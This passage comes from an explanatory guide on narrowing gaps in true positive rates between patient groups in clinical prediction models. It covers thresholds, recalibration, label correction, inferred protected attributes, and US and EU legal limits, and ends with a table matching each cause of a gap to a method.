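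Another option is to lower the threshold to 20% for both sexes. The model would then find 90% of women's cases and 70% of men's, so the gap would shrink from 30 to 20 points and the model would still find every case it finds now. But the clinic would have to follow up 750 people instead of 250. If it has room for only 250, finding more of the men's cases means raising the women's threshold and missing more of the women's cases.

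Separate thresholds require knowing each patient's group at prediction time, so a clinic also needs a rule for patients who decline to state their group. It should check the true positive rate for these patients as a separate group.

### Recalibration, better labels and more data

Recalibration is suitable when the recorded outcomes are trustworthy but the predicted risks are wrong for one group. For each group, the team fits

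log-odds of the condition = a + b × log-odds predicted by the model

on validation patients. The intercept a moves all the group's risks up or down, and the slope b spreads them out or pulls them together. With few cases, it is safer to fix b at 1 and estimate only a.

Recalibration narrows a TPR gap if the model underestimates risk in the group with the lower TPR. Suppose 55% of men with a predicted risk of 40% have depression. Correcting the prediction to 55% moves these men above a threshold of 50%, so the model detects more cases. If the model underestimates risk in the group with the higher TPR, recalibration widens the gap. Recalibrating a reweighed model within each group can also undo the reweighing. Seven of the 35 studies in the *Strategies* review recalibrated the outputs, and only three changed the outcome that the model predicts.

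Better labels deserve more attention than those figures suggest, because every other method relies on the labels. In the earlier example of missed diagnoses, a team using recorded diagnoses to set thresholds would see equal TPRs for women and men and change nothing, although the model missed a much larger share of men's true cases than women's. Reassessing even a sample of undiagnosed men would reveal the problem, and the corrected labels would improve training, calibration and testing.

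When a group has too few patients, more data can raise its TPR without making predictions worse for other groups. Dang and colleagues recommend collecting adequate data before trying any bias-reduction technique. The US heart risk equations offer some support for this advice. Horsfall and colleagues report that a later investigation found that the version developed on a more diverse dataset reduced the differences between Black and White patients in estimated risk and statin recommendations.

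A team can estimate whether more data would help before paying for it. It trains the model with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the group's training patients, keeps all other training patients the same, and plots the group's TPR. If the TPR is still rising at 100%, recruiting more patients from the group is promising. If it levels off early, the group probably needs different features or better measurements.

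### When the team has to guess the protected attribute

Many health records lack ethnicity or other protected attributes, so some researchers infer them from names and addresses. Wang and Singh tested how errors in the inferred attribute affect reweighing, resampling, the disparate impact remover and three later-stage methods. They used a random forest throughout and measured fairness by the disparate impact ratio, inverting any ratio above 1 so that the maximum is 1.

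Two of the datasets had known attributes. One had data on reoffending for 7,214 people, with race as the attribute, and the other covered 30,000 credit card customers, with gender as the attribute. Wang and Singh flipped the recorded attribute for some people to simulate 11 levels of accuracy from 0% to 100%. They applied each method using the altered attribute, then measured fairness using the true one.

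For reweighing and resampling, fairness improved steadily as the inferred attribute became more accurate. Below 50% accuracy, these methods favoured the wrong group. For the disparate impact remover and group thresholds, fairness followed a V-shaped curve, with the best results at 0% and 100% accuracy. If every man is labelled a woman and every woman a man, the labels still separate the two groups perfectly, so a method that only makes the groups alike still works. At 70% to 80% accuracy, all six methods performed similarly. Results were similar whether the errors were random or concentrated in one group.

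The third dataset contained tweets by 736 politicians. The task was to predict their party, and three existing models inferred their gender with a balanced accuracy of 72% to 77%. The models correctly identified 83% to 88% of the men but only 57% to 68% of the women. Without mitigation, the ratio was 0.52. The last column averages the results from the three gender models.

| Method | Ratio with true gender | Ratio with inferred gender |
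|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Reweighing | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Group thresholds | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Every method still helped, with little change in balanced accuracy, but none reached 0.8 with the inferred attribute. Wang and Singh recommend inferring a two-valued attribute only if the inference is at least 75% accurate. They suggest methods that depend less on the attribute, such as the disparate impact remover, when accuracy is near 75%, and any of the six methods when it is above 90%.

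The table gives little support for choosing the remover at 75%. Its ratio fell the least when the attribute was wrong, but it also started lowest, and reweighing had a higher ratio with all three gender models. The differences are small, and the test set had only about 147 people, so the ranking could easily change.

Reweighing needs an accurate attribute. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of women and men, with a prevalence of 20% in women and 10% in men, and software guesses each person's sex correctly 75% of the time, with errors at random. The guessed groups then have a prevalence of 17.5% and 12.5%, so the weights are too close to 1, and a quarter of the patients get the weights meant for the other sex. Reweighing reduces the difference in prevalence between actual women and men only from 10 percentage points to 7.7. At 90% accuracy, the difference would fall to 3.8 points.

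In the politicians' data, reweighing kept about half of its benefit, more than this calculation suggests. The inferred gender came from the politicians' posts, so its errors were probably correlated with the features. Wang and Singh did not use health data or measure TPR. A health team should ask a sample of patients for the attribute directly, to measure the accuracy of the inference and check the final TPRs.

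### Legal limits on using protected attributes

Even when a clinic knows the attribute, using it may be a clinical or legal mistake. Horsfall and colleagues describe a 2024 review by a US health research agency, which concluded that the benefits and risks of removing race from clinical algorithms depend on the context. In lung transplantation, researchers predicted that race-neutral equations would shorten waits for Black and Asian candidates by 4.3 days and lengthen them for White and Hispanic candidates by 1.1 days. The same equations could disqualify more Black adults from jobs that require a lung function test, such as firefighting.

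In the United States, the main rules for clinical tools are in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), which implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. The American College of Radiology explains that these rules prohibit discrimination through patient care decision support tools. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) also requires covered healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rules do not ban those inputs. They also do not prescribe particular steps for identifying the risk, according to a letter on AI from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

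A court ruling in October 2025 left these duties in place. The court struck down provisions that had expanded the definition of sex discrimination (HHS, 2026). The American College of Radiology considers future enforcement uncertain.

A second change concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. In July 2026, HHS stopped treating unequal effects alone as a violation, although it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the department also removed a provision that let programmes give special consideration to race to reach underserved groups. This makes race-based thresholds or repairs legally riskier, since they explicitly use each patient's race. A reweighed model without race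 among its inputs does not use a patient's race to make predictions, but the general ban on discrimination still applies to it. A hospital should take legal advice before using either approach.

European Union data protection law places special restrictions on using data about health and ethnic origin, but not about sex or age. The AI Act of 2024 lets developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, use the specially restricted data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data would not be enough, limit access to the data and delete it afterwards. This permission covers building and testing a system, so it does not clearly extend to recording each new patient's ethnicity to choose a threshold. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed widening the permission and delaying the rules for high-risk systems, so developers need to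 check which wording and dates are in force.

### Matching the method to the cause

If a gap has several causes, a team should correct wrong labels and faulty measurements first, because doing so changes the size of the remaining gap. "Group known" in the table means that the clinic knows each new patient's group and may lawfully use it.

| Cause of the gap | Classifier | Group known at prediction? | Methods worth trying |
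|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly chance | Any | Either | More test cases before any treatment |
| Label measures something else, such as cost | Any | Either | A different label |
| Under-recorded cases | Any | Either | Chart review and corrected labels; if that is impossible, weights based on an outside estimate of prevalence |
| Too few patients in a group | Any | Either | More patients from that group |
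| Feature measured differently between groups | Any | Yes | Corrected measurements; otherwise the disparate impact remover on that feature only |
| Feature measured differently between groups | Any | No | Correction at the source, or a model without the feature |
| Predicted risks wrong within a group | Any that predicts a risk | Yes | Recalibration within the group |
| True difference in prevalence | Any that predicts a risk | Yes | Group thresholds on an unweighted model |
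| True difference in prevalence | Logistic regression | No | A lower threshold for everyone; reweighing, which now works only through proxies |
| True difference in prevalence | Random forest or gradient boosting | No | A lower threshold for everyone; reweighing, with a partial effect likely |
| True difference in prevalence | Nearest neighbours | No | Resampling, or software with weighted votes |
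| True difference in prevalence | Large neural network | No | A lower threshold for everyone; reweighing with early stopping or a stronger penalty |
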